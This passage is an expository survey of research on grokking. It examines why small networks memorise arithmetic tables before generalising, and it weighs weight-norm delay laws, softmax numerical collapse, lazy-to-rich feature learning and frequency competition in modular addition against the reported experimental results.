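The third condition, that the general rule is slower to learn, is the only one that involves time. To measure it, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for a given modulus. Their *generalisation time* is the number of epochs until a network gets 99% of the unseen examples right. Their *memorisation time* is the number of epochs a network of the same size needs to get 99% right on an equally large training set with random inputs and answers, where there is no rule to find.

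The network should grok if it memorises the training answers faster than it finds the rule, and should otherwise generalise without delay. Small networks did generalise without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the answers. The ability to memorise is therefore not sufficient for grokking, because memorising also has to be faster than finding the rule.

Both times fall as networks get larger, but not in the same way. For a network with N weights and modulus p, Song and Ye fitted

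memorisation time = B exp(γK/(CN))

generalisation time = A p^a N^(−b)

Here K is the number of bits needed to store the training answers if they were random, C is the number of bits a network can store per weight (about 0.785), and the other constants come from fitting the curves. For modulus 113, K is about 43,300 bits, and the formulas give:

| Weights in the network | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
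|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 870 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 50 | 80 |

So grokking should begin at around 240,000 weights. To test the idea without relying on the formulas, Song and Ye compared the point where the measured curves crossed with the smallest network that grokked in all ten seeds. Across ten moduli from 97 to 139, the two rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But the crossing point was typically about 48% too high, and this error varied with the training settings.

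A larger modulus means more examples to memorise. Larger networks memorise faster, but they also generalise faster. The fitted formulas predict that above a modulus of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), no increase in network size makes memorising fast enough relative to generalising, so no network should grok consistently. Song and Ye then trained networks on larger moduli. Some sizes still grokked in every seed at 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes they tried did at 193, 197 or 199. At 197, reducing the training fraction from 50% to 40% or less restored consistent grokking, as the theory predicts, because there was less to memorise.

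The general trend was therefore right, but the limit was wrong. When Song and Ye measured both times directly for six moduli from 173 to 197, the curves still crossed in every case, which the formulas had ruled out. Even at 197, with half the table, 31 of 177 runs had a delay of one to six epochs. Grokking stopped being consistent only in the sense that at least one seed in each group of ten had no delay.

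Most of these delays are short. At modulus 113, networks with 138,000 to 155,000 weights count as grokking consistently, although their shortest delays were two or three epochs, or a few dozen updates. In the running case, the delay was more than 8,000 updates. The boundary also depends on how training accuracy is measured. Song and Ye measured it with dropout on, which understates a network's accuracy. With dropout off, memorisation times were two to fourteen times shorter. The results are good evidence about whether a delay occurs, but much weaker evidence about what makes a delay long.

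They also don't predict when a network will generalise. Song and Ye obtained the generalisation time by training networks on the real task and waiting for them to generalise, so that time is an input to the comparison. They note that their measure of the delay uses the same accuracy curve, so the comparison is not an independent forecast. The formula for generalisation time can estimate when a network of a new size will generalise, but only after being fitted to other completed runs.

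### More data and the speed of learning

The critical size suggests that networks should generalise sooner the further their training set exceeds it. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured this effect in a sweep of 384 settings on modular addition and division, using simple networks without attention. The number of steps before grokking was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the training fraction, so doubling the data cut it to about a quarter.

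This supplies the missing unit of time, but the relation can't hold near the critical size. The running case grokked at around step 10,000 with 30% of the table. Kataria's exponent implies that a network with 12% would grok at about step 65,000, but Varma and colleagues' run with 12%, on the same task and architecture, took about 18 million steps. Kataria's sweep could not have shown this because it used no training fraction below 30%. Varma and colleagues leave open why grokking time rises so steeply on small training sets and why general circuits develop slowly.

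More data doesn't always speed up generalisation. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to fill in a table of scores for aligning two short strings of letters, a calculation used to compare DNA sequences. The networks generalised fastest with an intermediate number of examples and needed more updates when given more examples than that. In three-digit multiplication, additional data helped at first and then made little difference.

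So and colleagues then attached four random bits to each answer in the alignment task. The networks could only memorise these bits, and doing so took longer with more examples, as expected if memorising becomes harder as the training set grows. But the networks also took longer to find the rule, which does not follow from harder memorisation alone.

So and colleagues traced one cause in a simpler task, where each cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Over all possible rows, the value of a single neighbour gives no information about the result. In a small sample the two are correlated by chance, which seems to give the network an easy first step towards the rule. This correlation is weaker in larger samples. To restore a similar correlation, they trained networks on rows with more 1s than 0s. Networks with large training sets then learned the rule in far fewer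 updates, even though the test rows had no such bias.

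## The view that shrinking weights set the clock

Comparing the efficiency of two circuits can't predict how many steps grokking will take, but weight decay shrinks weights at a definite rate. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the delay before a network generalises is mainly the time its weights take to shrink. In their view, a network memorises with large weights and generalises with small ones, and weight decay takes thousands of steps to shrink the weights enough.

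### Networks that start too large

The idea goes back to *Omnigrok*, in which Liu and colleagues measured how well networks perform at different weight norms. They held the norm fixed during training by rescaling the weights after every step, then plotted the final losses against the norm. With small training sets, the training loss was L-shaped, high for very small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss was U-shaped, low only in a middle range.

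A network that starts above this range can fit its training examples almost at once without generalising. Its training gradients then nearly vanish, so it moves towards the range slowly, mainly through weight decay. A network that starts within the range should generalise without delay.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to imitate another network from 100 examples. When its weights started at half their usual size, it generalised quickly with or without weight decay. When they started at twice their usual size, it never generalised without weight decay, grokked with a little and generalised quickly with a lot. With these larger initial weights, the strength of weight decay didn't affect how long the network took to fit its training examples, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to that strength.

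Liu and colleagues propose a reason why arithmetic networks grok even from ordinary initial weights. They argue that a network needs large weights to fit the examples while its embeddings are disordered, and much smaller ones once the embeddings have the right structure. Ordinary initial weights are therefore too large for the solution that generalises. In the set-up used in the running case, addition modulo 113, the weight norm rose during memorisation and later fell below its initial value as the network generalised. When the researchers started the network at 0.8 times the usual norm and held it there, training and test accuracy rose together and the delay almost disappeared.

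When weight decay was varied in this set-up, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some seeds consistently took longer than others, but the relation held for each seed separately. Weight decay therefore seems to set the speed of the process that leads to generalisation, while something that differs between seeds determines how long that process takes at a given weight decay.

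### Deriving the delay

Truong and colleagues turned this idea into what they call the norm-separation delay law. Let V be the square of the weight norm, V_mem its value at the memorisation step and V_post its value after the network has generalised. If the training gradients are negligible, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. It therefore multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², which is very nearly 1 − 2ηλ. After t steps,

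V ≈ V_mem e^(−2ηλt)

Setting V equal to V_post and solving for t gives the delay:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V_post) / (2ηλ)

In Truong and colleagues' experiments with seven moduli, V_mem was between 7.5 and 28.5 times V_post. With ηλ at 0.001, the formula gives delays of about 1,000 to 1,700 steps. The delay grows with the logarithm of that ratio, so even large differences in the norms change it fairly little, whereas halving the learning rate or the weight decay doubles it.

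The published law is weaker than this formula. It holds only up to a constant, meaning that the delay lies between two fixed multiples of ln(V_mem/V_post)/(ηλ). On its own, it can't give a number of steps. The proof also relies on several assumptions:

- The network first memorises its examples, with V_mem well above V_post.
- The training gradient vanishes wherever the network fits its examples, and the learning rate is small enough relative to the weight decay.
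- Near such solutions, the network's output is approximately linear in its weights. The condition that guarantees this calls for a width far above 2,000, while the networks in the experiments had a width of 128.
- Any network whose squared norm is clearly above V_post has a clearly higher test loss.

The last assumption is crucial because it links generalising to the weights reaching the right size, but the derivation gives no reason for it. In a simple layered network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same factor changes the size of the scores but not which answer scores highest. If weight decay only shrank the weights of a memorising network, the network would still be memorising, so something else has to change its answers during training.

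*Omnigrok* contains a sketch of what this might be. In a toy model of addition, Liu and colleagues track the logarithm of the norm and the disorder of the embeddings. Weight decay at first only shrinks the weights. Once they are so small that the training loss starts to rise, the gradients push back, and the network drifts along the boundary between low and high training loss while its embeddings become more orderly. The total time is

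t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηλ)

where L is the distance the logarithm of the norm has to fall, h is the amount of disorder the network has to remove, and θ is the angle of the boundary, which is smaller for larger training sets. The time is still inversely proportional to ηλ, but part of it now depends on structure that the network has yet to learn.

### How well the law fits

Truong and colleagues tested the law on 293 runs, of which 258 were on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. For arithmetic, they trained one-layer transformers on half of the possible input pairs. The table below compares some of their average delays with the formula.

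| Modulus | V_mem/V_post | Delay from the formula | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 28.5 | 1,680 | 2,086 |
| 89 | 16.8 | 1,410 | 1,328 |
| 113 | 9.3 | 1,120 | 671 |
| 127 | 7.5 | 1,010 | 585 |

The formula predicts the right order of magnitude and trend without any fitted constants. Predicted and measured delays correlated at 0.91 across 49 runs with seven moduli. But the measured averages differ by a factor of 3.6 and the predicted ones by only 1.7, so the norms explain the direction of the trend better than its size.

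The squared norm also fell almost exactly exponentially, at a rate of about 0.0014 per step. Weight decay alone would reduce it at a rate of 2ηλ, or 0.002, so the weights shrank more slowly than they would have without gradients, probably because the gradient updates partly offset the decay. Truong and colleagues instead compare the measured rate with ηλ, which is 0.001, and conclude that AdamW makes the weights shrink 41% faster than weight decay alone would.

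The formula fits the weight decay results fairly well. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, all the networks grokked, and a straight line in 1/λ explained 97% of the variance in the grokking step. The tenfold increase in λ reduced the average grokking step from 12,700 to 2,100, a factor of six. The delay itself, calculated from the paper's adjusted times, fell by a factor of about 12, compared with the factor of 8.5 that the formula predicts from the measured norms.

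The law seems to fail outside this range. At λ = 2, only three of ten networks grokked, after almost 44,000 steps on average, although V_mem and V_post were nearly equal (599 and 602). The formula predicts no delay when the two are equal, so it is badly wrong here unless these networks also took tens of thousands of steps to memorise.

The learning rate is a more serious problem for this view. Truong and colleagues report that a straight line in 1/η, where η is the learning rate, explains 92% of the variance in the grokking step, but that fit mostly reflects the slowest runs. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 20 delayed grokking by a factor of about 120, from step 840 to step 100,350. At the standard learning rate of 0.001, the fitted line predicts a grokking step slightly below zero.

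The delay was 3.5 times as long on multiplication modulo 97 as on addition. The researchers attribute this to the larger norm ratio, but by their formula the ratio should lengthen the delay only by a factor of about 1.2. The sparse parity result fits the law better. In all 15 runs, the squared norm ended up higher than at memorisation, so the law correctly predicts no delay.

The law does little to explain why one seed groks later than another. In the ten standard runs on addition modulo 97, the correlation between the predicted and measured delays is about 0.02. Truong and colleagues single out one run that memorised late, with an unusually low norm, and present its shorter predicted delay as a confirmation. But its measured delay was 1,000 steps, exactly the average of the ten. There is no sign of a strong relation, though a weak one could have been missed with so few runs and accuracy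 apparently recorded only every 200 steps.

The running case fits this view least well. It had the same learning rate and weight decay, and its delay was 8,000 to 9,000 steps. For shrinking alone to take 8,500 steps, V_mem would have to be about 24 million times V_post. Truong and colleagues measured a ratio of about nine for the same modulus and a transformer of the same size. The main difference between the two setups is that they trained on 50% of the table, while Nanda and colleagues trained on 30%.

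*Omnigrok* varied weight decay in that set-up and found that it still controls the timing. But most of the delay can't be time spent shrinking the weights at the rate weight decay sets. The longer formula from *Omnigrok* can allow for this, because its second term grows as the training set gets smaller. However, that formula comes from a toy model, and the disorder h and the angle θ are much harder to measure in a transformer than the weight norm is.

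### A sweep of 384 settings

Kataria's sweep also covered the learning rate and weight decay, with one seed per setting. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. A fit to these 297 gave

grokking step ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width of the network and D the training fraction. If only ηλ mattered, the exponents of η and λ would both be −1. According to this fit, doubling the weight decay brings grokking forward by 36% instead of 50%, and doubling the learning rate by 29%. The steepest factor is the training fraction, which enters the delay law only through its effect on the norms.

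The two papers disagree about weight decay partly because they measure different things. The law concerns the delay, while Kataria fits the grokking step, which includes the time the network needs to memorise. In Truong and colleagues' runs, memorisation did not get faster with stronger weight decay, so including that time weakens the apparent effect of weight decay. In their data, the exponent is about −1.1 for the delay but only −0.8 for the grokking step. Kataria's fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not grokked in time. Many of these slowest runs had low weight decay, so excluding them makes weight decay look less important than it is.

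The learning rate results are harder to reconcile. Truong and colleagues' sweep implies an average exponent of −1.6, which is steeper than −1, while Kataria's is shallower. Truong and colleagues used learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002, and Kataria used 0.001 to 0.03. Perhaps the effect is steep at low rates and levels off at high ones, so that −1 fits only in between. This is a guess, because Kataria's networks also had no attention layers, which could explain the difference instead.

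Kataria recorded the norms in 20 runs. In all 14 with a noticeable delay, the norm was lower at the grokking step than at the memorisation step, with a median ratio of 0.42. The norm at memorisation did not predict the grokking step (rank correlation 0.06), but this is weak evidence against the law. The law depends on the logarithm of a ratio of norms, which probably varied by about a factor of two in most of these runs, whereas ηλ varied by a factor of up to 900 across the sweep. Such large differences in ηλ would make any effect of the norm hard to see.

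Kataria adds that networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner, as one would expect from the law. But the paper gives no figure for this, and its appendix lists a similar claim among predictions that still need testing.

Kataria also conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1, generalisation is "structurally suppressed" however long training lasts, but the paper's own results conflict with this. Nearly 60% of the networks with a weight decay of 0.1 grokked. When Kataria repeated one of these settings with five seeds, all five grokked, after about 13,000 steps on average. Several settings with a weight decay of 0.3 also grokked every time. Low weight decay evidently makes grokking later and less reliable within a fixed number of training steps, but does not prevent it.

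### Holding the norm still

If the delay is the time a network's weights take to shrink, a network whose weights can't shrink should not generalise. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Khanh and colleagues, from the same group as the delay law, tested this on networks without attention. They first let the networks train freely on addition modulo 59. For a given weight decay, the norm at the grokking step varied by only 1 to 2% as the training fraction went from 30% to 65%. That norm looks like a threshold that a network must reach.

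They then held the norm at a chosen level after memorisation by repeatedly rescaling the weights. The networks grokked at every level. The median grokking step was about 1,500 at 0.85 times the usual grokking norm, 4,100 at the usual norm, 13,400 at 1.15 times and about 28,000 at 1.3 times. Up to 1.25 times the usual norm, the grokking step grew exponentially, roughly as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one.

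These results support the importance of the norm, but not the law's simple picture that a network groks when its weights shrink to a certain norm. A network held at its usual grokking norm needed no further shrinking, yet it still took about 4,100 steps to generalise. A network held 15% above that norm generalised without ever reaching it. The norm seems to affect how fast the network learns the general solution. In the growth equation used earlier, it would affect the rate r, which would roughly double for every 10% reduction in the norm. During ordinary training, shrinking would then speed up learning that is already under way.

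The size of the weights must affect when a network groks in some way besides changing the relative size of each update. An update of a given size alters large weights proportionally less than small ones, and Khanh and colleagues consider the objection that the norm matters only for this reason. If that were so, multiplying the learning rate by eight should have the same effect as dividing the norm by eight. But the higher learning rate made the networks grok only 1.7 to 3.2 times sooner, while lowering the norm from 1.15 to 1.00 made them grok about three times sooner.

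When the researchers rescaled the weights once and then let them change freely, training soon restored the norm, and the grokking step stayed within about 15% of its usual value. Starting with smaller weights did not help either, for the same reason. This qualifies the earlier claim that small initial weights remove the delay. In *Omnigrok*'s transformer experiment, Liu and colleagues also held the norm low throughout training, which is probably what removed the delay.

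The effect also depends on the architecture. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the network's activity and largely cancels out the size of the earlier weights. In such a network, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect. When the researchers removed the normalisation, the exponential relation returned and was about twice as steep. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a companion to the delay law paper, concludes from runs with matched norms that a change in the network's representations is a more direct sign of coming generalisation than the norm is.

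### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, including those in Power and colleagues' best-known run and the molecule task in *Omnigrok*. Liu and colleagues suggest that other features of training may also favour smaller weights. Such cases could then fit the shrinking view if the weight norm fell, but sometimes it rises. Khanh and colleagues cite work in which researchers replaced weight decay with a preference for other properties, such as sparse weights, and the norm often grew while the networks generalised.

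Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular division without weight decay, using Adam, which lacks AdamW's separate weight decay step. As in Power and colleagues' run, test accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 steps. During that time, the norm of the last layer repeatedly grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the norm levelled off. The network's internal representations barely changed while the norm was growing but changed quickly at the spike, and test accuracy often jumped at the same time.

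Thilak and colleagues called these cycles slingshots and found that networks trained without weight decay almost never grokked unless slingshots occurred. Slingshots and grokking both disappeared when the researchers increased ε, a small constant in Adam that limits how much it can amplify tiny gradients. With the largest value they tried, the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. On this evidence, slingshots looked like a second cause of grokking with its own timing.

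Later work traced them to rounding errors. A function called softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities. Let m be the margin by which the right answer beats all the others combined. The loss on that example is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. Once m exceeds roughly 16.6, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the right answer's score. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. In their networks without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in. Using 64 bits postponed the collapse and let the networks generalise further.

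*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains how this leads to slingshots. The gradients that lower the wrong answers' scores are not rounded to zero, so the gradients for the different answers no longer balance. This makes the output weights and the representations drift in opposite directions, and each drift reinforces the other. Eventually the margin on some examples falls below the threshold and the missing gradient returns. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, and because that average is tiny by then, Adam takes an enormous step. The spikes disappeared when the researchers computed only the scores and the loss in 64 bits.

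In modular division, each spike still came with a step up in test accuracy. But spikes do not generally help. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) showed this by rewriting the loss to avoid the rounding error. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks with the corrected loss grokked sooner for all five seeds and reached 100% test accuracy, compared with 94% for the standard loss. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a single spike around step 1,250 reduced test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

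Barron and colleagues argue that spikes appear to help only in networks with layer normalisation and no weight decay. There, a spike enlarges the weights without changing the scores, which makes later updates smaller relative to the weights, much as lowering the learning rate would. The rounding error can change the grokking step even with weight decay, so it is also a reason for caution about published delays. The running case should be largely unaffected, because Nanda and colleagues computed their loss in 64 bits.

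The strongest evidence against the shrinking view is a further experiment by Prieto and colleagues, which shows that networks can grok without a falling weight norm. They prevented collapse by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks then grokked on three standard tasks without weight decay, slingshots or other regularisation, while their weight norms rose substantially.

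Prieto and colleagues explain the delay differently. They argue that after memorisation the gradient mostly scales up all the scores, usually by scaling up the weights. This changes none of the network's answers and leaves little of the gradient for learning anything useful. To test this, they removed the part of the gradient that enlarges the weights along their current direction. On addition modulo 113, the network then generalised quickly, without the usual long plateau.

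This intervention doesn't decide between the two explanations, since it also removes the main way the weights grow. Both explanations imply that a network learns faster when something restrains the growth of its weights, as weight decay does. The experiment does show that a network's weights need not shrink for thousands of steps if they never grow too large.

Truong and colleagues reply to cases like these by restricting their law to training with weight decay, and Khanh and colleagues restrict theirs to networks in which the norm sets the scale of the output. These limits are reasonable, and most work on grokking in arithmetic uses weight decay. But even within them, the norm has to be combined with an account of how quickly the general solution forms to explain why the delay at modulus 113 was about 700 steps when training used half the table and more than 8,000 when it used 30%.

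## Theories that derive the delay from how features are learned

If the weight norm mainly affects how fast a network learns the general solution, a theory of the timing still has to explain the learning itself. Some researchers try to derive what a network will learn, and how long it will take, from the equations that describe how each training update changes the weights. Most of these theories explain the delay as the time the network needs to learn useful *features*, the quantities that its earlier layers compute from an input and its last layer combines into an answer.

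### Lazy and rich training

A network can fit its training examples without learning new features. Its random initial weights already make each neuron respond differently to the inputs, and with enough neurons, small weight changes can combine these responses into the correct outputs on the training examples. Researchers call training *lazy* while the outputs change but the features barely change, and *rich* once the features change too.

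During lazy training, the output approximately follows a linear formula:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + g(x) · (w − w₀)

Here x is the input, w the weights and w₀ their initial values. The vector g(x) lists how much the output would change for a small change in each weight at the start of training. An update on one example x changes the output for another input x′ in proportion to g(x) · g(x′), a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. A lazy network therefore generalises only if inputs that are similar by this measure tend to have similar answers.

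Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network groks when it first fits its training examples lazily and learns features only later. They give three conditions for a delay:

- The initial features suit the task poorly.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
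- Training starts out lazy.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues published a related theory the same year for networks with weight decay. They proved that large initial weights and small weight decay can lead a network to settle first on a lazy solution and later switch sharply to a different kind. But as Xu, Vardi and Safran point out in *To Grok Grokking* (2026), the proof guarantees only that the network approaches a point that meets certain conditions for an optimum. Such a point need not be the best solution, so the result does not prove that the network groks.

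Kumar and colleagues' main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of a weighted sum of D input numbers. The network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise with its initial features, but only on the order of D with learned features. When the training set is between these sizes, the test loss should fall only once the features change.

Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy the network was by multiplying its output by a constant α. With a large α, tiny changes in the weights can fit the examples, so the features hardly change. They also divided the learning rate by α², so that the outputs initially changed at the same speed for every α. Raising α lengthened the delay continuously, and a small enough α removed it. They then varied α in Nanda and colleagues' addition transformer, and the delay nearly vanished at α = 0.15.

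This is another reason the initial weight norm matters, since large initial weights also make training lazy. In Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network, doubling the initial weights had about the same effect as quadrupling α. Their account also covers cases where the norm rises, as it did when a two-layer network without weight decay grokked addition modulo 23. But it predicts only which changes lengthen the delay, not how long training takes. Kumar and colleagues also write that grokking with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which the transformer used, remains poorly understood.

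### A solvable model of the delay

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a model simple enough to give an actual waiting time. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. The input contains a *core feature* equal to εy, which is small but always has the right sign, and d *nuisance features*, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. The model's output is

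f = uv(εy) + w · z = θy + w · z, with θ = εuv

where z lists the nuisance features, w their weights, and u and v are two further weights that the model multiplies together. The ideal solution has θ = 1 and w = 0. But in a training set of n examples, the nuisance features correlate slightly with the labels by chance, so the model can also fit the labels through w. This is its way of memorising.

On new examples, w · z is noise with standard deviation ‖w‖, the norm of w. Test accuracy is therefore Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. The model generalises only when θ is large compared with ‖w‖.

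Training minimises half the mean squared error plus (λ/2)(u² + v² + ‖w‖²), where λ is the weight decay. If u and v start out equal and the steps are small, this gives

dθ/dt = 2εθ(1 − θ − a · w) − 2λθ

dw/dt = (1 − θ)a − Cw

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The list a contains the chance correlations between the nuisance features and the labels. The matrix C describes how the nuisance features vary together in the training set, with λ added to each diagonal entry.

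The small factor ε slows only the first equation. The nuisance weights therefore settle quickly at the value that makes the second equation zero, w = (1 − θ)C⁻¹a, while θ has hardly moved. Let ρ = 1 − d/n. For large training sets, the term in brackets in the first equation is then close to ρ(1 − θ), because the nuisance features leave only a share ρ of the remaining error for the core feature to correct. Substituting this gives

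dθ/dt = 2ερ θ(1 − β − θ), with β = λ/(ερ)

Without weight decay, this is the growth equation used earlier for a generalising circuit, with r = 2ερ and g0 = θ0, the initial value of θ. Earlier, r and g0 were assumptions, but here they follow from the data and the initial weights.

It remains to find how large θ must become. The nuisance weights have a norm of about (1 − θ)s, where s = √((1 − ρ)/ρ). Since Φ(1.645) is 0.95, test accuracy reaches 95% when θ = 1.645(1 − θ)s, which means at

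δ = 1.645s/(1 + 1.645s)

Solving the growth equation for the time at which θ reaches δ gives

T = ln[(1 − θ0 − β)δ / (θ0(1 − β − δ))] / (2ερ(1 − β))

With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.83. If ε = 0.01, θ0 = 0.1 and there is no weight decay, the formulas give a training accuracy of 99.96% and a test accuracy of about 51% once the nuisance weights have settled. By time 1,100, θ has reached 0.5, but the nuisance weights still keep test accuracy down to about 63%. Test accuracy reaches 95% at about time 1,900, or 3,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.5. The model therefore fits the data, learns the core feature and generalises at three different times.

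| Change to the example | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1,900 |
| Core feature half as strong (ε = 0.005) | 3,800 |
| Weaker start (θ0 = 0.01) | 3,100 |
| 450 training examples | 850 |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | 2,500 |
| Weight decay of 0.001 | never |

A weak core feature, a weak start and a small training set all lengthen the delay. When Gning and Dohmatob simulated training with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, the formula closely matched the measured times. It also correctly predicted that the model would never reach the target when weight decay was too strong.

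Weight decay slows generalisation here because the core feature is weak. For θ to reach 1 with ε = 0.01, u and v must both grow to about 10, so their squares sum to 200, while the squares of the memorising weights sum to less than 10. Varma and colleagues' condition is that the general solution should need smaller weights than the memorising one. Here it needs larger weights, and the model still groks, because the core feature corrects errors that the nuisance features cannot.

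The model therefore needs more examples than nuisance features. With fewer examples, the nuisance features can fit the labels perfectly, so no error remains to strengthen the core feature, and test accuracy ends at chance. Transformers that grok usually have far more weights than training examples, so this mechanism may not apply to them. The core feature is also already in the model's input, so the model only has to learn how much to rely on it, whereas a network learning modular addition has to build its features first.

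Xu and colleagues solved a different model, in which weight decay has the opposite effect. It is a linear model with fixed features, and it has more features than training examples. The examples then determine the weights only in some directions. In the others, the weights keep their random initial values, which spoil the answers to new inputs until weight decay shrinks them. For random normal features and small ηλ, the number of steps before the test error can fall to E is at least

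ln[(m − n)ν² / (8mE)] / (2.02ηλ)

where m is the number of features, n the number of examples, ν² the variance of the initial weights and η the learning rate. With 1,000 features, 100 examples, ν² = 1, E = 0.01, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, this is about 12,000 steps.

In Xu and colleagues' model, the delay before grokking is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay (ηλ), as in the norm-separation delay law, but they also prove that grokking occurs. The model's features never change, so a long delay alone is not evidence of a shift from lazy to rich training. They say that a complete proof that such a shift makes a neural network grok is still an open problem.

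### How frequencies compete in modular addition

A theory of feature learning in modular addition has to explain where the waves come from. He et al. analysed how these waves grow in a two-layer network that squares each neuron's input. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. At a given frequency, its input weights contain a wave of height A and phase (sideways shift) φ, and its output weights contain a wave of height B and phase ψ.

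The two phases have to match. Squaring the sum cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) produces a term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). If the neuron's output wave is cos(wc + ψ), its contribution to the score for answer c includes a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ). This peaks at the right answer only if ψ = 2φ. Let D = 2φ − ψ be the misalignment. While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron develops independently according to

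dA/dt ≈ 2pAB cos D

dB/dt ≈ pA² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4B − A²/B) sin D

where p is the modulus. Training drives D towards zero, and the waves grow faster as they become larger and better aligned. A small initial advantage therefore becomes a large one. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and A = √2 B for both. The equations then reduce to dB/dt = 2pB². If one wave starts 10% larger, the other will have grown only tenfold by the time the larger one has grown 100-fold.

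He and colleagues call this a lottery, with the initial weights as the tickets. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate. This takes time at most of order (ln p)/(pκ), where κ is the initial size of the waves. The dependence on initial weights helps to explain why runs that learn the same algorithm end up with different frequencies.

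But it does not explain the delay, because the proofs assume the network trains on the complete addition table, which leaves no test examples. To study grokking, He and colleagues ran a separate experiment on 75% of the table modulo 23, with strong weight decay. When memorisation ended, around step 2,200, many neurons already leaned towards one frequency. Test accuracy was about 70%, all of it from pairs the network could answer by swapping the two numbers.

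Over the following steps, weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies and the test loss fell sharply, while the weight norm was still growing. The norm started to fall only after about step 10,000, as test accuracy slowly approached 100%. So in this run, much of the competition between frequencies took place before the delay began. He and colleagues describe the cleanup that followed but do not derive how long it takes.

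### Deriving the waves from the data

Wang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that training won't necessarily find Fourier features just because they can solve modular addition. The analysis by He and colleagues splits the weights into waves from the outset, so it assumes that waves are the right components to study.

Wang and colleagues start instead from statistics of the training examples. For each first number x, they count how often each second number y occurs with each answer z. In a complete addition table, the answer is always y moved x places around the circle, so the counts for x describe a shift by x. They show that, when the initial weights are small, these shifts determine the main part of the gradient.

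Shifting by x and then by x′ gives the same result in either order, so all the shifts share a set of basic patterns that each shift only multiplies by a number. Solving for the patterns that a shift by one place changes only in this way gives the waves, written in complex numbers, where a change of phase is a multiplication. The Fourier features therefore follow from the structure of the data, and the main part of the gradient acts on each frequency separately.

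The same equations show how weight decay can act as a filter. In the simplest case, a neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights all have the same strength q at some frequency. Then

dq/dt = Cq² − λq

where C is now a constant that sets the strength of the gradient. The frequency grows only if q starts above λ/C and otherwise dies out. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 80% of the addition table served as training data, with a tenth of the answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything and failed on the test examples. With a weight decay of 0.0001 it generalised, with 0.0005 it also forgot the random answers, and with 0.001 it could not learn the task.

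This answers the objection for the early part of training, when the weights are small. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to XOR, a different operation, and correctly predicted which frequencies would appear. They estimate how much an incomplete table disturbs the gradient, and the disturbance grows as the training fraction falls. But they do not derive when test accuracy rises.

### Tian's three stages

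Tian gives a reason why memorisation has to come first. In his two-layer network, the hidden layer computes features and the output layer turns them into answers. The hidden layer learns from an error signal that passes back through the output layer, whose weights start out random, so at first this signal is mostly noise. In this first, lazy stage, the output layer therefore learns to fit the training examples using the hidden layer's random features.

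If the output layer could fit the training labels perfectly, no error would remain and the hidden layer would stop learning. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit by keeping the output weights slightly too small. Tian shows that, for small weight decay, the signal that still reaches the hidden layer is proportional to the weight decay, shrinks as the network gets wider and points towards useful features.

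In the second stage, this signal drives each neuron independently towards a feature. For modular addition, each feature is a single frequency. Tian proves that no other stable features exist when the network trains on the full table with squared activations, so Wang and colleagues' objection applies less strongly to his theory than to He and colleagues' analysis. In the third stage, neurons with similar features repel each other, and the error signal shifts towards the features still missing.

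Part of the useful signal appears before the output layer has fitted the examples and doesn't depend on weight decay. Tian suggests this is why some networks grok without weight decay. It also led him to try setting the output weights to zero at the start, which removes the initial noise. Networks then learned features sooner, and some deeper networks did so after about 100 epochs instead of 1,000.

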